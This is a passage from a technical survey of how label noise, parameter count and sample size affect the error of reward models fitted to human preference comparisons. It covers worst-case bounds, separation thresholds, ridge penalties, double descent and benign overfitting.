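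It is one quarter if all scores are equal and shrinks exponentially as the range D grows. If feature vectors have length at most L, scores lie between −LB and LB, so D can reach 2LB. Zhu and colleagues use LB in the exponent for pairs and 2LB in one of their results for rankings. Chowdhury and colleagues use 2LB for pairs, which is safer.

When the largest score difference is 4.2, as between the two answers about the South African president, 1/γ² is about 295 times as large as when all scores are equal. Yet comparing those two answers gives only 17 times less information about the score difference than comparing two answers with equal scores. The bound grows by more than this because it treats every pair as if it were as one-sided as the most one-sided pair, and squares γ, which counts the loss twice. It gives the right dependence on d and n, but its constant is a poor guide to how many labels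 a real project needs.

Results for normally distributed features show how much the worst case exaggerates. Hsu and Mazumdar (2023), in *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression*, assume that every feature difference follows an independent standard normal distribution, and ask how many labels it takes to find the direction of the weight vector. Direction is what matters for ranking, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the order of the answers unchanged. Let β be the true length of the weight vector and ε the permitted distance between the true and estimated directions, each scaled to length 1. An ε of 0.1 means ranking about 97 per cent of pairs correctly. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the required number of labels is:

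| Length of the weight vector | Labels needed | For d = 2,000 and ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| β below 1 | d/(β²ε²) | 20,000,000 at β = 0.1 |
| β between 1 and 1/ε | d/(βε²) | 40,000 at β = 5 |
| β above 1/ε | d/ε | 20,000 |

When β is small, all pairs are close and the choices are almost random. Halving β then has the same effect as doubling the noise, and it quadruples the number of labels needed. When β is large, people choose the better answer nearly every time. At β = 10, no more than 8 per cent of choices go against the true order. Beyond a certain point, making the labels more consistent no longer reduces the number needed, and halving the permitted error doubles that number instead of quadrupling it. The factor d appears in all three rows. Even if the labels were perfectly consistent, about d/ε of them would be needed, so a model with many parameters needs many labels even without noise,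 and noise multiplies that number.

Hsu and Mazumdar consider only the randomness of choice, which mostly affects close pairs. For accidental flips, they cite a 1999 result that a simple averaging method succeeds with about d/((1 − 2h)ε)² labels, which contains the same product of d and 1/(1 − 2h)² as before. That many labels are enough for this method, but a better one might need fewer.

Direction is only half of the problem when developers also need the scale of the scores, as they do in reinforcement learning. Chen and Mazumdar (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Estimator and Improved Error Rate for the MLE*, study both parts under the same assumptions, for weight vectors of length R of at least 1 and at least a constant times Rd labels. A longer weight vector makes the votes more lopsided, so its direction is easier to find and its length harder. The best achievable error in the whole vector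 is of the order

√(Rd/n) + √(R³/n).

The error grows as a power of R rather than exponentially because normally distributed features always produce some close pairs, even when the weights are large, and those pairs supply most of the information. A dataset in which every comparison is between a good answer and a terrible one lacks close pairs, so its error would be nearer to the worst case of Zhu and colleagues.

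The second term, the error in the length, does not contain d. With the right estimator, finding the overall scale of the scores is therefore no harder for 2,000 weights than for 20, given enough labels to find the direction. This is an exception to the rule that noise causes more error in high dimensions. Plain maximum likelihood lacks this advantage because it tends to make the weight vector too long by an amount of order R²d/n. With a true length of 4 and 50 labels per weight, Chen and Mazumdar's first-order formula predicts a fitted length of about 4.17. They have not proved that the excess is unavoidable for maximum likelihood in finite samples, but their simulations agree with the formula, and they construct a corrected estimator that removes the excess.

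### Directions the data barely cover

Noise adds the same amount of error in each of the d directions, but only when the error is weighted by the data. In directions where the compared answers seldom differ, the same weighted error corresponds to a much larger error in the parameters themselves.

Suppose developers collect 1,000 comparisons, only ten of which involve a caveat, and the answers in those ten pairs differ in no other way. The true weight on the caveat is 0.2, so people prefer the answer with the caveat 55 per cent of the time. The squared error in the fitted weight is about 4/10 = 0.4, so the typical error is about 0.6, three times the true weight. In 26 per cent of such datasets, most of the ten people will prefer the answer without the caveat, and the fitted weight will have the wrong sign. In another 23 per cent, the vote will be tied. But because only one pair in a hundred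 involves a caveat, this error adds just 0.004 to the weighted error. Developers who looked only at the weighted error would not notice the problem until they used the model on answers with many caveats.

Bad coverage can also come from the pattern of comparisons. Shah and colleagues analyse several patterns, including a "barbell", in which items are compared within two groups but only one pair links the groups. With two groups of ten items, there are 90 pairs within the groups and one between them. If people compare each of these pairs 100 times, the estimated gap between the groups depends on 100 of the 9,100 labels. With 200 items, the linking pair is one of 9,901, so estimating the gap as precisely takes nearly a million labels. Spreading comparisons evenly over all possible pairs gives an unweighted squared error of order d²/n. For the barbell, Shah and colleagues prove that the worst-case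 error is at least of order d³/n.

Adding parameters makes poor coverage more likely, because each added feature is another direction in which the compared answers may hardly differ. Label noise causes the largest errors in those directions, where there are few other labels to offset a wrong one. Training a language model to increase its scores can push it towards answers that the data cover badly, so some methods lower the scores of those answers.

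### Why a correct ranking can need fewer labels

Ranking a pair correctly only requires an error smaller than the true score difference. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee and colleagues turn this condition into a lower limit on the share of pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. For any threshold m,

share ranked correctly ≥ (share of pairs that truly differ by at least m) − (average squared error)/m².

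The last term follows because errors larger than m must be rare if the average squared error is small. With an average squared error of 0.1, at most 0.1/4 = 2.5 per cent of pairs can be in the wrong order if all pairs differ by at least 2. If the smallest difference is 0.2, the formula guarantees the same accuracy only once that error has fallen to 0.001, which takes a hundred times as many labels.

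Pukdee and colleagues call the true score difference the *margin*. They bound the average squared error by a measure of model complexity divided by the *connectivity* of the data, which describes how well the compared pairs cover the differences that matter on new cases. For linear scores, connectivity depends on how well the pairs cover the least covered direction. Accurate ranking therefore requires both large margins and good coverage. Large margins do not in themselves make the weights more accurate, which requires coverage in every direction.

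The researchers tested these predictions with small networks and artificial comparisons. In one experiment, they kept the true order of the answers but spaced the scores evenly, which enlarged the smallest margins. The networks then ranked more pairs correctly, especially when there were few comparisons, and improved most on the closest pairs. In another experiment, they varied how the rejected answers were chosen. Accuracy was consistently low when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy. Choosing comparisons to increase connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

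They also fitted four reward models, each a final layer of weights on top of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model. Each was fitted to 10,000 comparisons from a different public dataset. All four then ranked the same test pairs from one of those datasets, UltraFeedback. Another reward model had labeled these pairs.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Pairs ranked correctly |
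|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than the two safety-oriented datasets despite its smaller margins, which fits the theory. However, HH-RLHF was almost four times as well connected to the test pairs as PKU-SafeRLHF but did not give higher accuracy. UltraFeedback had an advantage because it was tested on its own kind of data. The datasets also differ in how noisy their labels are, so four results are too few to tell how much of the difference comes from margins and connectivity.

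Margins and connectivity can also work against each other. Developers often generate N answers to a prompt, pick the best and pair it with one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) derives the scores that a Bradley-Terry model learns from such pairs in the simpler case where the rejected answer is a fresh random draw. If an answer is better than a share f of all answers, its learned score is close to (N − 1) log f plus a constant. The score gap between an answer at the 90th percentile and one at the median is 0.6 when N is 2 and 4.1 when N is 8. But comparisons between two answers from the worse half fall from one in eight to one in 512, so the data contain almost no information about how to rank mediocre answers. The analysis assumes that whoever picks the best answer never makes a mistake. Human annotators could make more mistakes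 when picking the best of eight than when choosing between two, which would offset part of the gain from wider margins.

### Bounds that nobody can compute

Most of these results describe how the error changes with n, d and h, not how large it is in a particular reward model. In *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that existing bounds depend on quantities nobody can measure, such as the true parameters or the complexity of the class of reward functions. When Zhu and colleagues extend their bound to nonlinear models, it also includes a term that stays above zero even with unlimited data.

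The alternative has no unspecified constant in the linear case. If the data cover every direction, the squared error is at most

(d + 2√(d log(2/δ)) + 2 log(2/δ)) / (γ²n)

with probability 1 − δ, where γ is again the smallest slope of the logistic function. For nonlinear models, the paper approximates the reward function around the fitted parameters, so that its final bound depends on them instead of on the true ones. It then uses the result to keep the fit within the region that the data cover and to choose new comparisons.

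Because the linear bound has explicit constants, we can check how informative it is. With 20 weights, 1,250 labels without flips and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the bound is 0.57 for nearly equal pairs, about nine times the typical error of 0.064. If score differences can reach 4.2, the bound is about 170, which is too large to be useful. The range of scores is as much of an obstacle as before, so a bound we can compute may still not help.

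For nonlinear models the result needs further conditions. The model must be able to represent the true reward function, n must exceed a threshold, and the developers must know limits on how sharply the scores respond to changes in the parameters. The comparisons must also provide information about every direction in parameter space, but n comparisons can cover at most n directions. Training all seven billion parameters of LLaMA 7B on 10,000 comparisons leaves almost all directions uncovered, so the bound does not apply.

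## When the number of parameters approaches the number of judgements

The rate s²d/n describes the error of least squares on the answers that people rated. On new answers the error is larger, and the gap widens as d approaches n. If the features are independent and normally distributed, noise in the ratings adds, on average,

s² × d/(n − d − 1)

to the squared prediction error. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, prove this for every d up to n − 2 and credit Breiman and Freedman with the original calculation. With 1,000 ratings and s² = 1, the two errors are:

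| Parameters (d) | Error on the rated answers, s²d/n | Added error on new answers, s²d/(n − d − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 900 | 0.90 | 9.1 |
| 990 | 0.99 | 110 |

Noise still acts as a multiplier, since doubling s² doubles every error in the table. But the number of judgements no longer grows in proportion to the noise. Solving the formula for n shows that an added error of E requires

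n = d + 1 + s²d/E

ratings. The first part, d + 1, does not depend on the noise. With 2,000 weights and a target of 0.1, quadrupling s² from 1 to 4 raises the requirement from 22,001 to 82,001 ratings, almost fourfold. With a target of 1, it rises from 4,001 to 10,001, or two and a half times.

### Directions that the data miss by chance

Least squares estimates a feature's weight from the variation that the other features cannot account for. Even when the features are unrelated, d − 1 of them can reproduce part of any other feature's values by coincidence. A feature's values in n answers form a point in n dimensions, and the other features account for d − 1 of these, leaving n − d + 1. With 900 weights and 1,000 ratings, each estimate uses 101 dimensions of variation instead of 1,000. The squared error of each estimate averages s²/(n − d − 1), and adding these errors over all d weights gives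 the formula.

The same problem appears if we look at directions in parameter space. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give an expression for the error that, for independent features with variance 1, reduces to

(s²/n) Σ 1/vⱼ,

where vⱼ is the variance that the n answers happen to show along direction j. With unlimited data every vⱼ would be 1. With 900 features and 1,000 answers, they range from about 0.003 to 3.8. The fit divides the noise by vⱼ, so the squared error in the least covered direction is roughly 380 times what it would be with full coverage. Unlike a caveat that appears in only ten of 1,000 pairs, this direction is not rare in the population. The sample covers it badly by accident, and with d close to n such accidents are certain.

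When d is n − 1, n or n + 1, the average error is infinite because a few possible datasets have some vⱼ extremely close to zero, although the error in any one dataset is large but finite. Hastie and colleagues don't assume that the features are normally distributed or uncorrelated, and for large n and d they obtain almost the same formula, s²(d/n)/(1 − d/n).

### Comparisons without a finite fit

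Maximum likelihood on comparisons can fail well before d reaches n. Suppose ten pairs differ only in correctness, the true weight on correctness is 4, and all ten people choose the correct answer. A weight of 5 makes these choices more probable than a weight of 4 does, and a weight of 50 makes them more probable still, so no finite weight maximises the likelihood. The same happens with many features whenever some set of weights ranks every training pair the way people labelled it, a condition statisticians call *separation*, because doubling those weights always improves the fit.

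Without accidental flips, each person in the example has a 98.2 per cent chance of choosing the correct answer, so the ten choices are unanimous in 83 per cent of such datasets. A flip rate of 0.05 reduces this to 50 per cent. Noise makes a finite weight more likely here, because a single wrong choice stops the weight from growing without limit. *Finite Sample Rates for Logistic Regression with Small Noise or Few Samples* stresses that separation can occur in a dataset of any finite size.

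With many features, separation changes from very unlikely to almost certain at a particular ratio of d to n. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, derive this threshold for normally distributed features, which in our case are the feature differences within pairs:

threshold = minimum over t of the average of (Z − tV)₊².

V is the true score difference of a pair, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, with a positive sign if the label agrees with the true order and a negative sign if it does not. Z is independent standard normal noise, and the subscript + means negative values count as zero. If the labels are coin tosses, the best t is 0 and the threshold is one half, a value Cover had already found in the 1960s. So 2,000 random labels almost always have a finite fit with 900 weights and almost never with 1,100. As the true score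 differences grow, people choose more consistently and the threshold falls towards zero. In simulations with 4,000 observations, Candès and Sur found that the change from finite fits to none occurs where the formula predicts. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to other models of binary choice and to a wider family of feature distributions.

The formula also shows what accidental flips do. Suppose that people always know which answer has the higher score and that the only errors are flips at rate h. The threshold is then:

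| Flip rate h | Ratio d/n above which separation is almost certain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.26 |
| 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |

With 3,000 weights and 10,000 comparisons, maximum likelihood has no finite fit if 5 per cent of the labels are flipped, but it has one if 10 per cent are. Cleaner labels lead to separation with fewer weights, so noise and dimension do not always make each other worse. The cleaner dataset is still no worse a choice, because it contains more information about how to rank the answers, although maximum likelihood cannot determine the scale of the scores from it.

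### Inflated scores below the threshold

A finite fit can still be badly wrong. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulated 4,000 binary labels and 800 features, or five labels per feature, which many statisticians would consider enough. The true score differences had a variance of 5, so about 95 per cent of the choice probabilities lay between 1 and 99 per cent. With differences of this size, about a fifth of choices go against the true order, which is comparable with the flip rates of 0.16 to 0.25 implied by annotator agreement. The simulation had 0.2 features per label, well below the threshold of about 0.33 above which a finite fit no longer exists.

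The fitted weights were centred on 1.499 times their true values and scattered much more widely than the classical theory predicts, with a standard deviation of about 4.75 instead of 2.66. If people would split 80 to 20 on a new pair, the true score difference is 1.39. The fitted difference is centred on 2.08 and typically falls about 2.1 above or below that, so the model may predict anything from an even split to near-certainty.

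Sur and Candès also give the constants for ten labels per weight, with the same variance of 5. From these we can work out the error on new pairs:

| Labels per weight | Inflation of the weights | Average squared error in score differences | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.17 | 1.3 | 88% |
| 5 | 1.50 | 5.8 | 82% |

Halving the number of labels here more than quadruples the squared error, whereas under the d/n rate the error would only double. With five labels per weight, the squared error is 5.8, which is larger than the 5.0 that would result from giving every answer the same score. The model still ranks 82 per cent of pairs correctly. Most of the error comes from the fitted weights being too large overall, and multiplying them all by about 0.48 would reduce the squared error to 1.4 without changing any rankings.

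Both the inflation and the scatter increase with signal strength, so more consistent annotators produce more inflated weights. But accidental flips shrink the weights of a plain Bradley-Terry fit. The two errors can partly cancel, so scores of a plausible size are weak evidence that the labels are clean or that there are enough of them.

Correcting the inflation requires knowing the strength of the signal. Sur and Candès propose discarding labels until the rest can be separated, then estimating the strength from the ratio d/n at which this happens. The strength gives the factor by which to divide the weights. Zhao, Sur and Candès (2022), in *The asymptotic distribution of the MLE in high-dimensional logistic models*, show that a common factor multiplies every weight even when the features are correlated. The correction cannot be applied once the full dataset is separated, as *Jeffreys-prior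 penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) emphasises.

Real reward models may well have too many parameters per comparison for maximum likelihood to have a finite solution. For example, a final layer of 4,096 weights on LLaMA 7B, fitted to 10,000 comparisons, has 0.41 weights per comparison. At that ratio, there would be no finite solution if the features behaved like normally distributed ones and the score differences had a variance of 5, although there would be one if the labels were pure noise.

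These calculations also apply to preference data because the Bradley-Terry model with features is a logistic regression. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) notes the same for a more general version. Exact results for reward models at a fixed ratio d/n seem to be rare, even in work from 2025 and 2026. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theory with an emphasis on the case where the numbers of items and comparisons both grow. Chen and Mazumdar's analysis of maximum likelihood covers features but assumes enough labels per weight to avoid separation.

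### Double descent

If developers keep adding parameters beyond the point where the model can fit every label, the prediction error usually falls again. Many settings of the weights then fit the data perfectly, and a method that picks small weights can do well. The error curve, with its peak in the middle, is called *double descent*. The name is recent, but *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the phenomenon back about three decades, at least to work by Opper.

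Belkin and colleagues illustrate the peak in error with 40 ratings and up to 100 randomly chosen features. The noise in the ratings has variance s² = 0.04, and the true scores have variance 1. Their formula gives a total prediction error of 1.0 with no features, 1.7 with 20, 26 with 38, 1.6 with 60 and 0.67 with all 100. Little of the peak comes from errors in the ratings. A model with 38 features leaves out 62, and whatever these contribute to the true scores acts as noise in the fit. The formula adds the variance of this missing part to s² and multiplies the sum by 1 + d/(n − d − 1), where d is the number of features used and n is the number of ratings. A reward model has the same problem if people value something that its features do not describe, even if every label is right.

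Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, tested whether neural networks behave in the same way. They trained image classifiers of different widths on CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures in ten classes, with varying shares of the labels replaced by random wrong ones. They trained for 4,000 passes through the data, long enough for the larger networks to fit every label. With the original labels, the test error levelled off near the size at which the networks could just fit the training set, but with added label noise it peaked there. More noise also moved the peak towards larger models, because a network needs more capacity to memorise wrong labels. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the error peaked even without added noise.

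*Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) accounts for the difference by splitting the error into bias, which remains after averaging over many training sets, and variance, which changes from one training set to another. As networks grew, bias fell steadily, while variance rose and then fell. Without noise, variance rose too little to outweigh the falling bias. Wrong labels increased the variance enough to produce a peak in the total error. This matches the linear case, where noise multiplies a term that is largest near d = n.

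For neural networks, Nakkiran and colleagues locate the peak using *effective model complexity*, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly, rather than the parameter count. This depends on the length of training as well as the network's size, so a large network can pass through the peak during training, with its error falling, rising and falling again. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that a model with barely enough capacity has essentially one way to fit the data, and that making it fit a few wrong labels distorts it everywhere. Consistent with this, averaging several networks helped considerably near the peak. They describe the explanation as an intuition, which theory supports only for linear models.

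More judgements can also make a model worse if they move it towards the peak in error. In one of the experiments, language-translation models of certain sizes did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) analyses the same effect with the number of weights, d, fixed and the number of ratings, n, growing. With 900 weights, and a variance of 1 for both the noise and the true scores, fitting 450 ratings with the smallest weights that reproduce them all adds an error of 1.5. The added error rises to 17 with 850 ratings, then falls to 9.1 with 1,000 and to 1.0 with 1,800. A team that doubled its ratings from 450 to 900 would therefore get a much worse model.

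*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) also found the peak in networks trained on modular arithmetic with some wrong answers, across different optimisers, noise levels and types of network unit. Models too small to fit every label often gave the true answer even on training examples with wrong labels, so their limited capacity filtered out some of the noise.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the 2019 experiments, specifies that the peak appears in models trained without early stopping or regularisation. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that common training methods, including early stopping, remove the peak, and that this may be why studies of how language models improve with size generally do not find it. The peak is therefore a much greater risk for reward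 models trained until they fit every label than for those whose training stops earlier or penalises large weights.

### What a ridge penalty removes and what it adds

*Ridge regularisation* adds a penalty for large weights to the quantity that least squares minimises:

(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Along a direction with observed variance v, ordinary least squares divides by v, while ridge divides by v + λ. The divisor can no longer come close to zero. In exchange, the estimate keeps on average only a share v/(v + λ) of the true value. With λ = 0.9, a direction with an observed variance of 3.8 keeps 81 per cent, and one with a variance of 0.003 keeps almost nothing. Ridge thus largely gives up on directions about which the data contain little information.

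For independent features and 1,000 ratings, with a variance of 1 for both the noise and the true scores, the added prediction error is approximately:

| Parameters (d) | No penalty | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 1.0 | 0.41 |
| 900 | 9.1 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | infinite on average | 0.62 |
| 1,100 | 10 | 0.64 |

Giving every answer the average score would produce an error of 1. At 900 parameters, the fit without a penalty has an error about nine times as large, while the ridge fit's error is clearly below 1. The penalty reduces the error from noise from 9.1 to 0.18, but it also shrinks the weights to an average of 41 per cent of their true values, which adds a bias of 0.41. At 100 parameters the penalty hardly changes the result, because the data already cover every direction well.

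In this setting the best λ is s²d/(n‖w‖²), so the penalty should grow with both the noise and the number of parameters per judgement. Developers know neither s nor the true weights, but they can choose λ by cross-validation, fitting the model with each candidate λ on some of the ratings and checking how well it predicts the rest. Errors in the held-out ratings raise the measured error of every candidate by about the same amount, so they do not bias the choice. Hastie and colleagues prove that in large samples cross-validation works as well as knowing the best λ. They also show that the best ridge fit beats the fit without a penalty at every ratio d/n when the true weights have no special alignment with the directions in which the features vary most.

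*Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proves that the best penalty removes the peak for certain linear models with uncorrelated features of equal variance. The prediction error then never rises as the model or the dataset grows. The paper's experiments show that a well-chosen penalty can also reduce the peak in neural networks.

The bias varies by feature. Ridge shrinks a weight most when the compared answers seldom differ in that feature, so a reward model may give too little weight to a rare but important property, such as a warning about a dangerous dose. Collecting more pairs that differ in that property reduces the bias much faster than collecting more of the usual pairs, few of which do.

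With comparisons, the penalty also guarantees a finite fit, because beyond some point increasing the weights raises the penalty more than it lowers the logistic loss. In the example of ten unanimous choices between a correct and an incorrect answer, adding λw² to the average logistic loss gives a weight of 2.8 if λ is 0.01 and 4.7 if λ is 0.001. The true weight is 4, but the ten labels alone can't show which value is closer to it. Both weights rank every such pair correctly, but in reinforcement learning the larger one would push the language model about 1.7 times as strongly towards correct answers. The developers' choice of λ therefore partly determines how far the training moves the model.

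## When parameters outnumber judgements

When a model has more parameters (d) than judgements (n), infinitely many settings of the weights usually reproduce every judgement exactly, including the wrong ones. This is the case when developers train all seven billion parameters of LLaMA 7B on 10,000 comparisons, or fit a final layer of 4,096 weights to 1,000 ratings. These settings give different answers on new examples, so the error there depends on which setting the training procedure reaches.

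### How training selects one solution

Suppose an answer has two features, both equal to 1, and a rating of 4. Any two weights that add up to 4 fit this rating exactly, such as 4 and 0, 2 and 2, or 104 and −100. The *minimum-norm solution* is the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, here 2 and 2. The ridge fit approaches this solution as the penalty shrinks to zero.

Gradient descent can reach this solution without a penalty term. It changes the weights in small steps that each reduce the loss. Hastie and colleagues show that it converges to the minimum-norm solution if it starts from zero weights and minimises squared error. Each step adds multiples of the rated answers' feature vectors to the weights, so the weights are always a combination of those vectors, and only one exact fit has that form.

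With comparisons, the data are almost certainly separable when d is much larger than n, whatever the labels, so maximum likelihood has no finite solution. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) explains that if we code the labels as +1 and −1 and treat them as ratings, the minimum-norm solution fits them all exactly, so it separates the data.

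Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that the weights then grow without limit while their direction converges to that of the *maximum-margin solution*. Among all weight vectors of the same length, this solution makes the smallest score difference in any training pair as large as possible. (Pukdee and colleagues use "margin" for true score differences, whereas here it refers to fitted ones.) The direction converges this way because each judgement moves the weights with strength 1 − F(w·xᵢ), which is about e^(−w·xᵢ) for large score differences. As the weights grow, the pairs with the smallest score differences therefore outweigh all the others, and training keeps widening those differences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes the maximum margin in classification as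 the counterpart of the minimum norm in regression.

The direction settles very slowly. After t steps the loss is of order 1/t, but the distance from the maximum-margin direction is typically of order 1/log t, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. Real training runs may therefore stop well short of the limit. Soudry and colleagues add that other optimisers can converge to a different direction, including Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. As training continues, the scores keep growing and the model becomes increasingly confident about the pairs it ranks wrongly, so its loss on held-out comparisons can rise even while its ranking improves.

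### When all features vary equally

For numerical labels, Belkin and colleagues give the exact error of the minimum-norm solution when the features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. For d of at least n + 2, the average squared error in the scores of new answers is

(1 − n/d)‖w‖² + s² × n/(d − n − 1).

The term with ‖w‖² is lost signal. The fitted weights lie in the n-dimensional subspace spanned by the rated answers. A random subspace of that size in d dimensions contains, on average, a fraction n/d of the squared length of the true weights. The fit misses the rest, however accurate the ratings are.

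The part with s² comes from errors in the ratings. When d is much larger than n, the feature vectors of different answers are nearly perpendicular, and each has a squared length of about d. The fit can therefore reproduce an error e in one rating by adding e/d times that answer's feature vector to the weights, which hardly affects the other ratings. This change has a squared length of e²/d, and n such changes add up to about s²n/d. More features make each change smaller because the fit can spread it over more weights.

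With 1,000 ratings and a variance of 1 for both the noise and the true scores, the formula gives:

| Parameters (d) | Error from noise | Lost signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 10.1 | 0.09 | 10.2 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 1.01 |

Beyond the peak near d = n, adding parameters therefore reduces the effect of noise. Raising s² from 1 to 4 adds 3.0 to the error at 2,000 parameters but only 0.33 at 10,000. The noise term at 10,000 parameters is 0.11, the same as at 100 parameters, where the data cover every direction well.

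But the model with 10,000 parameters is still poor. Giving every answer the average score would produce an error of 1, and none of the fits in the table does better. A thousand ratings contain information about only a thousand directions, so the model would miss the other nine thousand even if every rating were perfect. The exact fit can be useful when the signal is stronger. If the true scores have a variance of 4, the error with 2,000 parameters is 3.0, compared with 4 from giving every answer the average score. With 10,000 parameters, the error rises to 3.7 because the model loses more of the signal, even though the noise term shrinks.

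The table assumes that each model contains every feature that matters. In Belkin and colleagues' example with 40 ratings and 100 features, the smaller models leave out some that matter. Using all 100 features is best in that example if the developers choose features at random and the true scores vary at least 1.7 times as much as the noise. If the developers could add features in order of importance, the best number would be at most 40. Having more parameters than judgements therefore helps mainly when developers don't know in advance which features matter.

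Extra features also help if they are imperfect measurements of a few underlying qualities. Hastie and colleagues analyse such a case and find that the total error can fall steadily as d grows beyond n. Each new feature adds information about the same few qualities, so the signal does not spread over more and more directions.

### Benign overfitting

In real data, the features vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when the minimum-norm solution can reproduce every noisy rating and still predict almost as well as the true weights. This is called *benign overfitting*.

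Let u₁ ≥ u₂ ≥ … be the variances of the features along perpendicular directions, from the strongest to the weakest. After setting aside the k strongest directions, Bartlett and colleagues describe the rest by two *effective ranks*:

rₖ = (Σ uᵢ) / uₖ₊₁  and  Rₖ = (Σ uᵢ)² / Σ uᵢ²,

where the sums run over all i above k. If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both ranks equal the number of those directions. If a few of them dominate, both are smaller.

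Let k* be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least a constant times n. Apart from constants, noise then adds

s² × (k*/n + n/R),

where R is the effective rank Rₖ at k = k*. The term k*/n is the ordinary cost of estimating k* weights from n ratings. The term n/R is the cost of storing the errors of n ratings in the weak directions. Benign overfitting needs few strong directions compared with n and very many weak ones. If k* is not small compared with n, noise adds at least a constant multiple of s².

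For example, a model might be trained on 1,000 ratings and have ten strong directions with variance 1 and 100,000 weak ones with variance 0.0001 each. Then k* is 10, R is 100,000, and noise adds about 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 times s². With only the ten strong features, the noise term would be about 0.01 times s², so the larger model fits every wrong rating exactly while adding only about 0.01 times s² to the error from noise. It reproduces an error in a rating by giving tiny weights to thousands of weak features that happen to fit that answer. In a new answer, the same features take unrelated values, and their contributions nearly cancel.

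The weak directions must also have a small total variance, because together they act like a ridge penalty on the strong ones. In the example their total variance is 10, which acts roughly like a penalty λ of 10/1,000 = 0.01, so the strong weights keep 99 per cent of their true size. If each weak direction had a variance of 0.01, the equivalent penalty would be 1 and the strong weights would shrink by half. The need for a small total variance corresponds to another condition in the paper, that r₀ must be small compared with n.

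Storing noise in weak directions is a problem if some of them matter. In the example, the fit recovers only about 1 per cent of a true weight on a weak direction. The model may then almost ignore a rare but important property, as it may with a ridge penalty.

The conditions for absorbing noise harmlessly are strict when the number of directions is infinite and their variances stay the same as n grows. The variances must fall only just fast enough for their total to stay finite, and a decay of 1/k^a is too fast for any a above 1. If the number of directions is finite but grows faster than n, many more patterns work, including a few strong directions plus a small, equal variance in all the others.

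### Flipped labels

Chatterji and Long (2020), in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, prove a similar result for binary labels and the maximum-margin solution. For comparisons, their assumptions mean that the feature differences form two clouds. If the first answer is better, they scatter around a point at distance m from the origin, and if the second is better, around the opposite point. An adversary may then choose which labels to corrupt, up to a small share h. With high probability, the share of new labels that the fitted model predicts wrongly is at most

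h + e^(−c m⁴/d),

where c is a constant. When labels are random flips at rate h, even a perfect model would disagree with a share h of new labels, so only the exponential term is avoidable. It vanishes if m⁴ grows faster than d.

In the example from PRISM, a flipped label on an easy pair pulled on the weights about 67 times as hard as a correct one. Chatterji and Long prove that this ratio is bounded in their setting, because the loss on one training example never exceeds a constant multiple of the loss on another. The model can use irrelevant features to fit the flipped labels, so it does not have to distort the weights on the relevant ones.

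However, too many irrelevant features are harmful. In a simulation with 100 labels, 5 per cent of them flipped, Chatterji and Long used 100 features that each matched the correct label 70 per cent of the time, then added as many as 2,900 random ones. The model fitted all the training labels in every run. Its error on new cases fell at first as they added random features, then rose as chance patterns in those features outweighed the useful ones.

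The theorem covers few real reward models. It requires d to exceed n² by a large factor, so with 10,000 comparisons, a model would need far more than 100 million features that vary separately. It also assumes that the two clouds are well separated, but many human comparisons are between answers of nearly equal value.

### When part of the noise persists

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) argue in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* that most practical methods fall between harmless overfitting and complete failure. They classify overfitting by the effect of noise as the number of labels approaches infinity. Overfitting is benign if the effect disappears, and catastrophic if the squared error grows without limit or a classifier does no better than guessing. In the intermediate case, which they call *tempered*, a fixed part of the error remains.

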